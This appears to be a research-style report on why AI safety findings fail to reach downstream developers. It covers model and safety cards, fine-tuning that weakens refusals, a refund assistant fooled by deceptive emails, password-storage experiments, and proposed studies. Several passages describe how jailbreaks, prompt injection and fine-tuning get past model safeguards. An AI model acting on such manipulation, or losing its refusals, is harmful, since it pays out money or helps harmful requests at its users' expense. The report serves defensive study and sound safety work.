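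But Anthropic leaves out much of what the Qwen card includes. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. Without the weights, the shop couldn't fine-tune Claude on its own computer and would have to rely on whatever fine-tuning service it could get.

The shop also couldn't assume that a long list of good results would hold in its own product. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A shop that gives the model a refund tool and customers' emails has created a new setting. In a shorter summary, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests to agents more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps somebody decide whether to upgrade, but the shop would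 still have to find out how often a dishonest email gets a refund.

### Reasons to publish less

Model makers have some good reasons to be brief. They can't foresee every product. Alibaba, for example, can't know that a bicycle shop will train Qwen on complaints about late deliveries. And a model card that tried to cover every product would be mostly irrelevant to each reader.

Important information can also get lost in long documents. Chae and colleagues cite research finding that mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. This is only partly convincing, because those readers include people like the shop's programmer, who can write software but has never studied machine learning and can't spare ten hours to read a system card.

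Some details would help attackers. If a maker published the exact prompts that got past its safety training, others could use them the same day. Han and Takahashi acknowledge a similar danger in their work, because they strengthen a model's refusals with a technique that other researchers have used to remove refusals. Staufer and colleagues included only security problems that were already public.

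Keeping weaknesses secret protects an open model less, because anyone can download it and look for them. A maker can also publish failure rates without the prompts that caused the failures. For example, a developer who reads that a model complied with 9 of 500 harmful requests, mostly about fraud, gets an idea of what to test, while an attacker learns very little.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't expect makers to reveal proprietary training techniques. But none of these arguments is a good reason to leave out the number of safety tests, the version tested or the share of failures. Writing a model card doesn't take long either. In Liang and colleagues' study, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards of roughly 600 words for 42 popular models, taking about 40 minutes on each. Running proper safety tests would take longer, and a hobbyist who shares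 a model for free may not want to do it.

### Proposals for safety cards

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. The maker would list the other models that influenced the released model (for instance, by generating its training data), describe the safety training, and report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, role-play and jailbreaks. The card also has space for known failures and anything the maker didn't test.

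The part most relevant to the knowledge transfer gap is a notice to people who modify the model. It warns that the results apply only to this release and that safety does not automatically carry over to derivatives. It recommends a new safety check after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, and tells makers of derivatives to update or replace the card. A fine-tuner who had never heard of the research on harmless data would learn its main practical lesson from this notice.

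The template has weaknesses too. It makes benchmark results optional, and many items are tick-boxes, such as one for resisting role-play jailbreaks. A tick doesn't show whether a model resists nearly all such attempts or just most of them. The minimum recommended check after fine-tuning is a spot check of a few important scenarios, which could easily miss an infrequent failure. One item is the most effective way to bypass the model's safety, which a maker might reasonably prefer not to publish. The template is also several pages long, although Chae and colleagues themselves warn against overloading cards.

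Mamirov and colleagues suggest a smaller core of 20 to 30 fields in a standard format that software can read. This would make models easier to compare, and a hub or fine-tuning program could show the relevant fields at the right moment. Some programs already fill in parts of a card automatically. In 2022, two model-building tools had generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found.

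Language models can fill in more of a model card, but they can't provide results for tests that nobody ran. Toma and colleagues used one to generate cards for 48 popular models from the models' files and papers. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and most errors in the rest were minor. The generated cards differed more from the originals in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, and their quality depended heavily on whether the model had a research paper.

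Rao and colleagues tried to make the warnings more specific. Their software produces a report that matches risks from existing model cards and real incidents to a particular use and suggests precautions. They asked 50 developers to imagine arguing for a model's use in hiring, a high-risk application, and 74% preferred the new report to a standard card for this task. In a later study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between two models, and the new report led to more cautious decisions and better explanations. The report can suggest what to test, but the model still needs testing because the listed risks come from other models and past incidents.

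The effect of better documentation on what developers build is unclear. Liang and colleagues compared their 42 models with 92 similar ones and found that adding a card moderately increased downloads, but they didn't measure whether anyone used the models more safely. Rao and colleagues studied choices in an exercise, not finished products. Chae and colleagues leave the effect on misuse to future research and suggest experiments with downstream developers. In one such experiment, researchers could give half of a group of fine-tuners a card with the notice about modification and count how many in each half test their model again.

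## Why does safety knowledge fail to arrive or go unused?

There are five main explanations. Developers may never have come across the findings, or the research may answer questions they don't have. The findings may not come with instructions an engineer could follow. Developers may assume the model's maker has dealt with safety, or they may know about a risk but lack the time or a reason to act. Each explanation is probably true of some developers, but the remedies differ.

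Most of the evidence comes from what developers say about themselves. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI, a broad field that includes safety, fairness and privacy. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for finding possible causes but poor for ranking them, partly because it is easier for developers to say they had no time than to admit they had never heard of a practice. Computer security has some better evidence, from experiments in which researchers observed what programmers did.

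### Developers have not come across the findings

Nobody could keep up with all the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from just five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025, or about 150 a month. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, or about 19 a month, and many other institutions publish too.

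The vocabulary also makes the right papers hard to find. One of the most useful for the bicycle shop is titled *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. A programmer who wonders whether training on old emails could make an assistant less safe is unlikely to search for those words. Experienced colleagues might pass the knowledge on, but one IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that few senior people had built agents. Another had trouble telling the good testing tools from the rest.

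Developers don't have to read research papers to learn the main lesson of the fine-tuning research, which is to test a model again after fine-tuning it. A course, a manual or the fine-tuning software could teach them that. The problem would then be that nobody puts the lesson where developers will see it, which is consistent with how little safety information most model cards contain.

Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI has grown in industry, although many people still lack training and expertise. This suggests that developers have heard of AI's risks, but not necessarily of any particular finding.

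### Researchers study other questions

Strauss and colleagues argue that safety research concentrates on models in the laboratory and neglects what happens once people use them in products. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords about high-risk uses and problems, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
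|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| **Share of all generative AI papers** | **6%** | **4%** |

Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the main guardrails a downstream developer can add. Strauss and colleagues also found little or no published research on how widely or how well developers who access a model through an API implement guardrails.

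They suggest two reasons for the neglect. Companies have records of how people use their models that outside researchers can't get, but publishing evidence of harm could hurt sales or invite lawsuits. Many researchers are also more concerned about catastrophic risks, which they expect to come from the model itself. Someone who shares that concern could accept the counts and still think the priorities are right.

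The 4% and 6% overstate the neglect because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The same study reports the proportion of papers on each topic that count as safety research, which implies that up to about a sixth of the safety papers covered one of the eight topics. The keyword search may also have missed relevant papers, such as medical papers that mentioned only patients, because the medical keywords were terms like "hospital" and "clinician".

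None of the listed keywords concerns fine-tuning or prompt injection, so we can learn little from the counts about research on either. Researchers have since published many experiments on models given documents, tools and hostile emails. And the 2023 finding on harmless training data concerned something downstream developers do all the time, so a lack of relevant research can't explain why they don't seem to mention it. The lack of research on guardrails is a more serious problem. The shop's programmer might find nothing on which guardrails usually work for a firm of ten people.

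### Nobody has turned the findings into steps

After learning that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the programmer still needs to know which test to run, how many failures are too many, and what to do if the assistant fails. Gao and colleagues see insufficient guidance as the main challenge for developers, and note that policies and standards are often too general for everyday work. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, but that few of these fit a particular product, industry or way of working.

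Some developers know about a risk but take only a weak precaution because they have nothing better. One person at IBM called the team's disclaimer about possible errors "a crappy solution" that amounted to giving up.

However, developers don't always ignore a risk when they lack instructions for dealing with it. Some of the IBM developers gave a risk higher priority because it was hard to deal with. One put leaks of confidential data near the top because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Others worried less about risks that looked easy to fix.

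Some findings have already become usable steps. Singapore's procedure for testing chatbots is fairly concrete, and a refund limit takes only ordinary programming. If the shop's programmer has never heard of the procedure, they can't use it, just as they can't use a research paper they have never heard of. But a developer who knows the general lesson and can't find a suitable test after an afternoon of searching does lack instructions.

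### Developers rely on the model's maker

Relying on a supplier is often sensible. Hardly any web developers check the mathematics in their encryption software, and a large AI company can afford much more safety testing than a bicycle shop. A developer who assumes that Meta or Alibaba has dealt with safety is partly right, but only about the original model.

A developer who first tries a company's own chatbot may also expect an assistant they build on the same model to behave just as well. Strauss and colleagues point out that many of the safeguards in such apps may be missing when a developer reaches the model through an API.

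#### Responsibility along the supply chain

An AI supply chain is the series of organisations that contribute to a finished product, such as the model's maker, someone who fine-tunes it, a cloud company and the shop. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes engineer interviews in which Widder and Nafus (2023) found that dividing AI systems into modules could also divide responsibility. Engineers took responsibility for the parts they controlled directly and could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain.

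This division of labour lets people build large systems without understanding every part, but it works badly for preventing harm that comes from combining the parts. The maker of a model and the programmer who writes a refund tool can both do their jobs properly, and the combined system may still pay out money to anyone who writes a sufficiently deceptive email.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the firm at the end of the chain may not know about a risk:

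- **A supplier keeps the information to itself**, probably for commercial reasons. For example, a model's maker may not publish its worst test results.
- **A supplier doesn't know that it has created a risk.** Someone who shares a fine-tuned model may have weakened its refusals by accident.
- **The risk appears only when somebody combines the parts.** No supplier could have found it by testing its own part alone.

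More openness would help only with the first of these. The other two require someone to run a new test, and each organisation can easily think that this is another's job. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which everyone can plausibly blame another part of the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) likewise includes gaps between organisations among the conditions that prevent anyone from being held accountable. Both works explain how responsibility can disappear, but neither shows how often this happens.

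#### Why engineers see harm as someone else's task

In interviews, engineers disagreed about who was responsible for an agent's behaviour. An IBM developer said, "I'm the tech guy", and regarded any remaining unpredictability in the agent as the organisation's responsibility. Another thought an office worker was to blame if the agent worked badly, since it was only a tool. A third disagreed, because nobody would want to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. One team had to work around a security weakness in a tool it depended on, because the team that owned the tool did not consider the weakness a priority.

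Even before today's chatbots, the developers studied in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to their users. They mostly thought of their own duties in terms of contracts, customers and the law. One who worked on healthcare felt more directly responsible for users' well-being, so engineers may see their role differently when the risk of physical harm is visible.

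In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one participant described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", which made it hard to hold anyone responsible. But other developers in the study insisted that their colleagues should accept responsibility and not blame the data.

A developer may skip safety testing after fine-tuning because they wrongly believe that the original results still apply. A sentence on the model card could correct this belief. Another developer may know that the results no longer apply but think that testing is somebody else's job. The sentence would not help this developer much, because they need a manager or customer to decide who is responsible for testing.

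### Developers lack time, staff or reward

A safety test takes work from the developer now, while most of the benefit may go to other people later, if at all. The IBM developers cited engineering costs more than any other obstacle, and some pointed out that restricting an agent's tools also makes it less useful. Deng and colleagues found that companies' support for this kind of work is uneven.

A developer who suspects that a test will bring bad news has a reason not to run it, even if the test is simple. The shop could run the same few hundred requests before and after fine-tuning in an afternoon, so the effort seems a weak excuse for skipping the test. But after a bad result, the programmer would have to repair the assistant, delay the launch or explain to the owner why it was going ahead anyway.

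### Knowledge or incentives?

The main disagreement is over whether developers would act if they knew more, or whether they already know enough and need a reason to act. Experiments on how programmers store passwords come closest to testing this.

A website shouldn't store passwords in plain text, because anyone who stole the database could read them all. The usual precaution is to store a hash, a scrambled version that is impractical to reverse. A good system also adds random data, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and uses a deliberately slow hashing method so that attackers can't test billions of guesses a second. Registration works just as well without these precautions, so an ordinary test won't reveal that they're missing, just as it won't reveal weakened refusals.

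#### What the programmers did

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to a day to write the registration code for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, while the other half believed the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the experiment to 40 students, including 18 of the original 20.

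Many of the students who did badly said they would have been more careful for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish a site for sharing sports photos (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*). They randomly varied whether the job description asked for secure storage and whether the job paid €100 or €200. The main comparison excludes one freelancer who had guessed that the job was a study.

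| Experiment | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 20 students (2017) | 7 of 10 hashed them | 0 of 10 |
| 40 students (2018) | 14 of 20 tried to store them securely | 2 of 20 tried, and neither succeeded |
| 42 freelancers (2019) | 13 of 21 hashed them in their first version | 4 of 21 |

With only 42 freelancers, the size of the effect is uncertain. The odds of a hashed first version were about 6.6 times higher for freelancers the researchers had told, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 37. The result is still unlikely to be due to chance, and it agrees with the student experiments.

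The result also doesn't seem to depend on deceiving the participants. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the freelancer experiment, this time telling participants it was research, and found that the deception had made no large difference. The team's overview, *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (2022), reports that developers employed by companies stored passwords more securely than students or freelancers, but that what they did still depended on whether anyone had asked for security.

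#### Many knew how but did not do it

A lack of technical knowledge explains little of the difference between the groups. In the 2017 experiment, six of the ten students who hadn't received the security instruction could explain hashing well in an interview afterwards, but none of them had used it. One of the two students who rated their own security expertise highest stored the passwords as plain text. The student who rated theirs lowest couldn't explain hashing correctly but used a ready-made function and scored 6 out of 7 for security, the highest score in the experiment.

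The instruction to store passwords securely showed the programmers that security mattered for this job and that the client wanted it, but gave no advice on how to do it. Some hadn't connected the job with security, including one student who said the project hadn't felt "related to security". Others saw security as the client's decision. Ten freelancers said it should be part of the job description, although three of them had received a description that included it.

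Students also expected someone else to handle the problem. One said that a real company would have another person who understood these things. Some AI developers think something similar about their suppliers or colleagues.

#### But many did it badly

Lack of knowledge was a serious obstacle for programmers who tried to store passwords securely. In the freelancer comparison, Naiakshina and colleagues counted any hashing as secure, even a fast, outdated method without a salt. Thirteen freelancers who had been asked for security hashed passwords in their first version, but only five of them scored 6 out of 7, which the researchers had earlier described as industry best practice.

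The researchers asked 18 freelancers whose first submissions stored passwords in plain text to store them securely. Twelve added hashing, but only four stored the passwords securely. One called the job "a piece of cake" and added an outdated method within ten minutes. Others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in seconds, and one of them thought the result would be "very tough to decrypt".

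Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues found similar misplaced confidence among developers in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021). They asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password, and asked half to first write down how the code should behave. Writing this down had only a small positive effect on security, and many developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

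Ready-made code did help students who tried to store passwords securely. Some students in the experiments used Spring, a set of programming tools with a built-in function for secure password storage. All but one of the Spring users who added any security scored 6, while students who had to put a solution together themselves scored from 2 to 6. This supports the idea that findings need to become usable steps, but in 2017 none of the five Spring users without the security instruction used the function.

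#### Money made less difference than asking

Higher pay had no statistically significant effect on security. Eleven of the 22 freelancers on the higher rate hashed passwords in their first version, compared with 6 of the 20 on the lower one. The sample was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect. The researchers also paid the same for a job whether or not it was secure, so the experiment is a poor test of rewarding security directly.

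Freelancers treated security as extra work. When the job description asked for security, 14 of 20 accepted at €200, but only 11 of 31 at €100. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add security afterwards. Higher pay therefore made freelancers more likely to take the job, though it didn't clearly improve their work.

#### How far the results carry over to AI

The bicycle shop's programmer is in a similar position to the freelancers. The owner asks for an assistant that answers customers, and nobody mentions refusals. The programmer would probably be more likely to address safety if the owner asked for a safe assistant.

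A programmer asked to make the assistant safe might well do the wrong thing. Most programmers have at least heard of hashing passwords, and good free code for it exists. Fewer have probably heard that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and no single function fixes that problem. The programmer might clean up the old emails and tell the model to be careful. Like using Base64 for passwords, this could look convincing but leave the main weakness in place. A shortage of knowledge therefore probably matters more in AI than it did for passwords.

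Other differences make the comparison less certain. The programmers in these experiments worked alone on small jobs, whereas a company's AI team may include several people who each assume someone else is responsible. The students all came from one university and the freelancers from one website. The main experiments also predate AI coding assistants, which might add hashing without being asked.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

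Each explanation makes different predictions about whether developers will test a model after fine-tuning it:

| Main obstacle | What we should see if this is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have not come across the finding | Few recognise it, and many start testing after a short, plain explanation | Developers who know about it test no more often than others |
| Research answers other questions | Developers do better on risks that researchers have studied in real products | They neglect well-studied risks just as often |
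| Nobody has turned the finding into steps | Developers who know about it ask what to run, and a ready-made test leads many of them to test | They know about a simple, free test but don't run it |
| Developers rely on the model's maker | They test their own code but not the model, especially if its maker has a good reputation | They still don't test after learning that the maker's results don't cover their version |
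| Developers lack time, staff or reward | Testing rises when a customer asks for results and falls before a deadline | They don't test even with enough time and a clear reward |

A customer's request alone wouldn't separate these explanations cleanly, because it gives the developer a reason to test and also tells them that the test exists and who is responsible for running it. The instruction in the password experiments was similarly ambiguous. Researchers could get a clearer answer by telling one group of developers about the effect of harmless data without asking them to do anything, and offering another group a bonus for a safe model without mentioning the effect.

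The reason probably varies by finding. For harmless fine-tuning data, the first obstacle seems most likely to be lack of knowledge, because even a developer with time and a financial incentive is unlikely to look for an effect that sounds impossible. By contrast, some of the IBM developers already worry about prompt injection, but they have no complete fix, and partial fixes, such as restricting what an agent can do, make the product less useful.

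## How could the gap be measured?

No published study seems to have measured the knowledge transfer gap directly. A search up to early December 2026 found only studies of related questions. To measure the gap, researchers would have to pick one finding, such as the effect of harmless training data on refusals, and check whether the same developers had received it, seen that it applied to them and acted on it.

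One reason is that safety researchers mostly study models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers and found that 93.8% relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that in every discipline they valued research on people more than they practised it, so the cause doesn't seem to be a lack of interest.

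### A formula for the losses

Once somebody has published a finding, the share of developers who apply it is:

share who apply it = *r* × *u* × *a*

Here *r* is the share of developers the finding reaches, *u* is the share of those who see that it bears on their work, and *a* is the share of those who then act. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | *r* | *u* | *a* | Share who apply the finding |
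|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| The finding reaches more developers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |
| More developers act on it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |

Doubling the share of developers who act makes more difference here than increasing reach by half. Action is the smallest share, so it also has the most room to grow. Reaching every developer would raise the starting 12% to 20%, but getting everyone who sees the relevance to act would raise it to 30%. A study that measured only the 12% wouldn't show which share to work on.

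The 18% figure is probably too high. The formula assumes that newly reached developers behave like the others, but the easiest developers to reach may be the ones who already care most about safety.

Some products are also safe by default. If tools automatically protect half of the 88% who don't apply the finding, then 56% are protected (12% + 44%), although only 12% applied it. Researchers who tested the finished products would find that 56% are protected and could easily conclude that the knowledge had spread well.

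Medicine has a similar model, in which doctors have to be aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and adhere to it. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (2011) reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found losses at every step, with median adherence of 34%. With advice on drugs, the biggest drop was from doctors who had adopted it to those who kept to it. With advice on medical management, more doctors were lost earlier, because many who knew of it didn't agree with it. In AI, the share of developers lost at each step probably also varies by finding, so a single average for "safety knowledge" would hide these differences.

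The medical model also treats agreement as a separate step, while the formula includes it in *a*. Researchers would therefore need to record why a developer didn't act, so that they don't count a reasonable decision to accept a small risk as part of the gap.

### Testing what developers know

The closest thing to a knowledge test so far is the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with certain terms. A third knew nothing about the "AI alignment problem" beyond perhaps the name, and 63% knew as little about "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

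Most of these experts were academics, only 16% worked in industry, and about 90% of the people invited didn't respond. The terms are also wrong for measuring this gap, because the bicycle shop's programmer could know that fine-tuning may weaken refusals without having heard any of them.

Another problem is that people rated their own knowledge, and different measures can give very different results. In *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*, a study of one hospital in Khartoum, 92% of the doctors were aware of guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% reported using them, but the researchers put adherence at 38%.

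A better test would describe a realistic case and ask what the developer would do. One question might be, "You have fine-tuned a chat model on 2,000 everyday questions and answers. The original refused nearly all harmful requests. What would you check before launch?" Existing experiments can supply cases with known outcomes. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with between 34% and 59% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, but with only 0.3% after training on maths problems. Asking developers to predict both results would show whether they wrongly believe that harmless data can't weaken refusals or that fine-tuning always ruins them.

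Even a good test can give misleading results, because participants may look up the answers or ask a chatbot. Multiple-choice questions also give people hints, so open questions should come first.

The result also depends on whether the test covers awareness or knowledge. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that an issue exists and matters, and knowledge as having the skills to deal with it. A test of awareness alone would probably underestimate the gap, and no written test can measure *a*.

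### Inspecting public code

Code is better evidence of what developers do. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. They looked for several kinds of tests:

| Type of test | Projects that had it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 87.3% |
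| Tests related to security or safety | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 49.7% |
| Tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 5.1% |

The share of projects that "test for safety" could therefore be 60% or 5%, depending on the definition. The last row is the most relevant for research on prompt injection.

But the projects outside the 5.1% may still have addressed prompt injection. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 93% had some kind of approval or authorisation control, and 70% could isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. A developer might reasonably put such limits first.

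Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard was present, not whether it worked. They warn that a control may cover one route to an action but not another. For example, the bicycle shop could block large refunds requested in the chat window but forget to block those requested by email.

Code also doesn't show why a safeguard is there. The developer may have read the research, copied a template or accepted whatever a coding agent wrote. A project with no visible tests may have private ones, and most companies' code isn't public.

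### Auditing released models

For the fine-tuning research, auditors can test the derivatives that people have shared. Results can differ widely even among models with the same parent and a similar purpose. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical questions. Its medical derivative UltraMedical did so for 61.2%, and another medical derivative did so for 4.8%.

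The maker of the safer derivative may have known about the risk and tested for it, or may have been lucky. The 34% and 59% in Cao and colleagues' Alpaca runs came from the same recipe with different random seeds. Auditors can assess each model correctly and still learn little about what its maker knew. To measure the gap, they would also have to ask the makers what they had tested.

The choice of questions also affects the result. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five open models, which complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The subject of the request explained 36% of the variation in compliance, and the choice of model only 15%. An audit with many surveillance questions would make almost any group of developers look careless. Comparing each derivative with its own parent on the same questions would remove much of this problem.

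### Timing the delay

Researchers could also time how long a finding takes to appear in manuals, software and everyday practice. In medicine, people often put the delay from research to practice at 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of such delays and found that few were comparable. Three estimates came to 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, as *How long does biomedical research take?* points out.

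These are some of the delays that researchers have measured, including a newer estimate quoted in *So what?*:

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | UK clinical guideline | Median 8, range 0 to 49 |
| First description of a treatment | Highly cited paper | Median 24 |
| Drug discovery | Sale | 10 to 17 |
| Landmark study | Use in half of cases | Average 15.6 |
| Publication, for five cancer-control practices | Implementation | Average 15, range 13 to 21 |

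*Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) traces the 17-year figure to a 2000 article by Balas and Boren, which is also the source of the 15.6 years. That total is made up of 6.3 years for a finding to reach reviews and textbooks and another 9.3 to reach half of practice. Use grew by about 3.2 percentage points a year, so it would take 15.6 years to reach 50%. At the same pace, it would reach 25% in about 8 years and 80% in 25, so the choice of end point alone can triple the estimate.

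The delay for prompt injection also depends on the end point chosen. The reference list of *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) includes a description of the attack from September 2022 and a 2023 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Prompt injection was on that list, and *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that it ranked first in the 2025 edition. If the end point is the first OWASP list, the delay was less than 16 months. If it is the day when half of popular open-source agents have a test for such attacks, the delay had already reached three years and eight months by May 2026, when Dai and colleagues drew up their sample, in which 5.1% of projects had such a test.

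A short delay doesn't prove that knowledge has spread, because developers may not read the manual. A change may also be hard to connect to the research. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a safety check by June 2025, about 20 months after Qi and colleagues published their finding, but OpenAI may have added it for other reasons.

Faster transfer isn't always better, either. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely used the heart drug lidocaine as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. A 2023 manual warning that fine-tuning always destroys refusals would have been quick but wrong.

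### Reviewing incidents

Reviewers could also check whether a known remedy was available for past failures. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components, so there are many cases to review.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) is a partial example of such a review. It matched 342 reported problems with an AI agent system called OpenClaw to 59 types of weakness in a standard catalogue, and collected 543 suggested remedies from online comments. But people wrote those comments after the problems came up, so they can't show on their own that a remedy was available earlier.

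Publication dates can show whether a remedy was already public when the developer released the product. Finding out whether the developer knew about it usually requires an interview with someone who may be worried about blame. Hindsight can distort judgments about whether the remedy would have prevented the failure, because a remedy looks obvious once the failure has happened. Showing some reviewers the original design without telling them what went wrong would help reduce this bias.

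Incident reviews can't supply *r*, *u* or *a* for developers in general, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed. Public warnings about particular models would allow a fairer comparison. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) proposes using a hub's security scans and advisories to find other people's software that uses vulnerable models. Researchers could then count how many affected projects changed within, say, 30 days of a warning, and compare them with similar projects whose model had no warning.

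### A feasible study of fine-tuners

One study could measure all three shares for the finding on harmless training data. It would need about 400 people who had fine-tuned a language model in the past year.

**Sample.** Researchers could invite a random selection of people who have shared derivatives of chat models on Hugging Face, leaving out quantised copies and models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. They would need 4,000 invitations at Field's response rate of 10%, or more than 20,000 at the rate of about 2% for Gao and colleagues' interviews. They would therefore probably have to pay participants and also recruit through freelancing sites, which would bring in developers who don't share their models. *Do you really code?* (2021) offers screening questions to check that online participants can program. Researchers should also deliberately recruit in Asia, since only 9 of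 the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review included participants from there.

In a behavioural check, each participant would get a small chat model, 2,000 harmless questions and answers, and a rented computer with a standard refusal test installed. They would fine-tune the model and hand it over ready for customers. With their consent, the researchers would log whether they tested the model's refusals after training and what they did about the result. Trial runs with several random seeds would help the researchers choose data that reliably weakens the model's refusals, so that anyone who ran a proper test would find a problem.

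Half the participants, chosen at random, would get a short, plain explanation of the finding with their instructions. The other half, the comparison group, would get a passage of the same length about saving computer memory. Neither text would mention a safety test. If 12% of one group and 24% of the other tested refusals, a study with 200 people in each group would detect the difference nearly nine times out of ten.

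**Test items.** The questions would come after the job, so that they didn't give away its purpose:

1. What should a developer check after fine-tuning a chat model? (An open question.)
2. A model was safe before training on everyday instructions. Do the old safety results still apply?
3. What if the training data were maths problems? (It still needs a test, though the damage is less likely.)
4. Which of these findings had you come across before today, and where? (The list would include an invented one, to catch people who claim to know everything.)

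Researchers would estimate *r*, *u* and *a* from the group without the explanation. With the invented shares from earlier, the finding would have reached 120 of its 200 members, 60 would see that it applied, and 24 would act. The estimate of *a* would rest on only 60 people, so if it were 40%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 53%. Researchers would need to count separately the people who ran the test out of habit, without knowing the finding.

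Participants should be free to use their usual AI assistants, and the study should record whether the person or the assistant decided to run the test. If the assistant ran it unasked, that would show that the developer was protected by default, not that the developer knew to run it.

People may also be more careful in a paid study than in their own work. To check this, the researchers could look at whether the model card for each Hugging Face recruit's latest derivative reports a safety test after fine-tuning, and ask recruits whose cards don't mention one whether they ran one. If many people tested the study's model but had never tested their own, the estimate of *a* would be too high.

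## Does it help more to teach developers or to build safety into their tools?

Building safety into tools probably helps more with dangers that are much the same for everyone, such as the loss of refusals after fine-tuning, because an automatic test works even for a developer who has never heard of the problem. Teaching matters more when the danger depends on the product. But nobody seems to have compared the two approaches among AI developers, and researchers have tested most built-in remedies on models without checking whether developers use them.

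### Checklists, lists and guides

Gao and colleagues propose a checklist of specific actions for preventing AI failures, which researchers and policymakers would keep up to date. It would replace vague rules such as "do not use untrusted third-party libraries", which doesn't explain how to tell which libraries to trust. Small teams might gain the most. At a large company, policy required one interviewee to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another interviewee, in a small team, relied on a verbal agreement that nobody would take devices with sensitive data out of the office.

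Gao and colleagues haven't tested such a checklist. They cite research which found that existing AI ethics checklists, including one called Deon, were hard for developers to access or use in practice.

Safety engineers raise the more basic objection that a checklist can't replace hazard analysis. In a hazard analysis, engineers start from a possible harm and work backwards through every combination of events that could cause it. For the bicycle shop, one harm would be paying a refund that isn't owed. A deceptive email might cause the model to issue one, or a customer might request the same refund once by email and once in the chat window. The shop could tick "set a refund limit" on a checklist without noticing that email and chat don't share a record of past refunds.

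Gao and colleagues accept this and call the checklist a "transitional tool" for teams that have no formal safety process. That seems reasonable, because a ten-person company is unlikely to carry out a hazard analysis, so its choice is between a checklist and nothing. The main risk is that the owner treats a completed checklist as proof that the assistant is safe.

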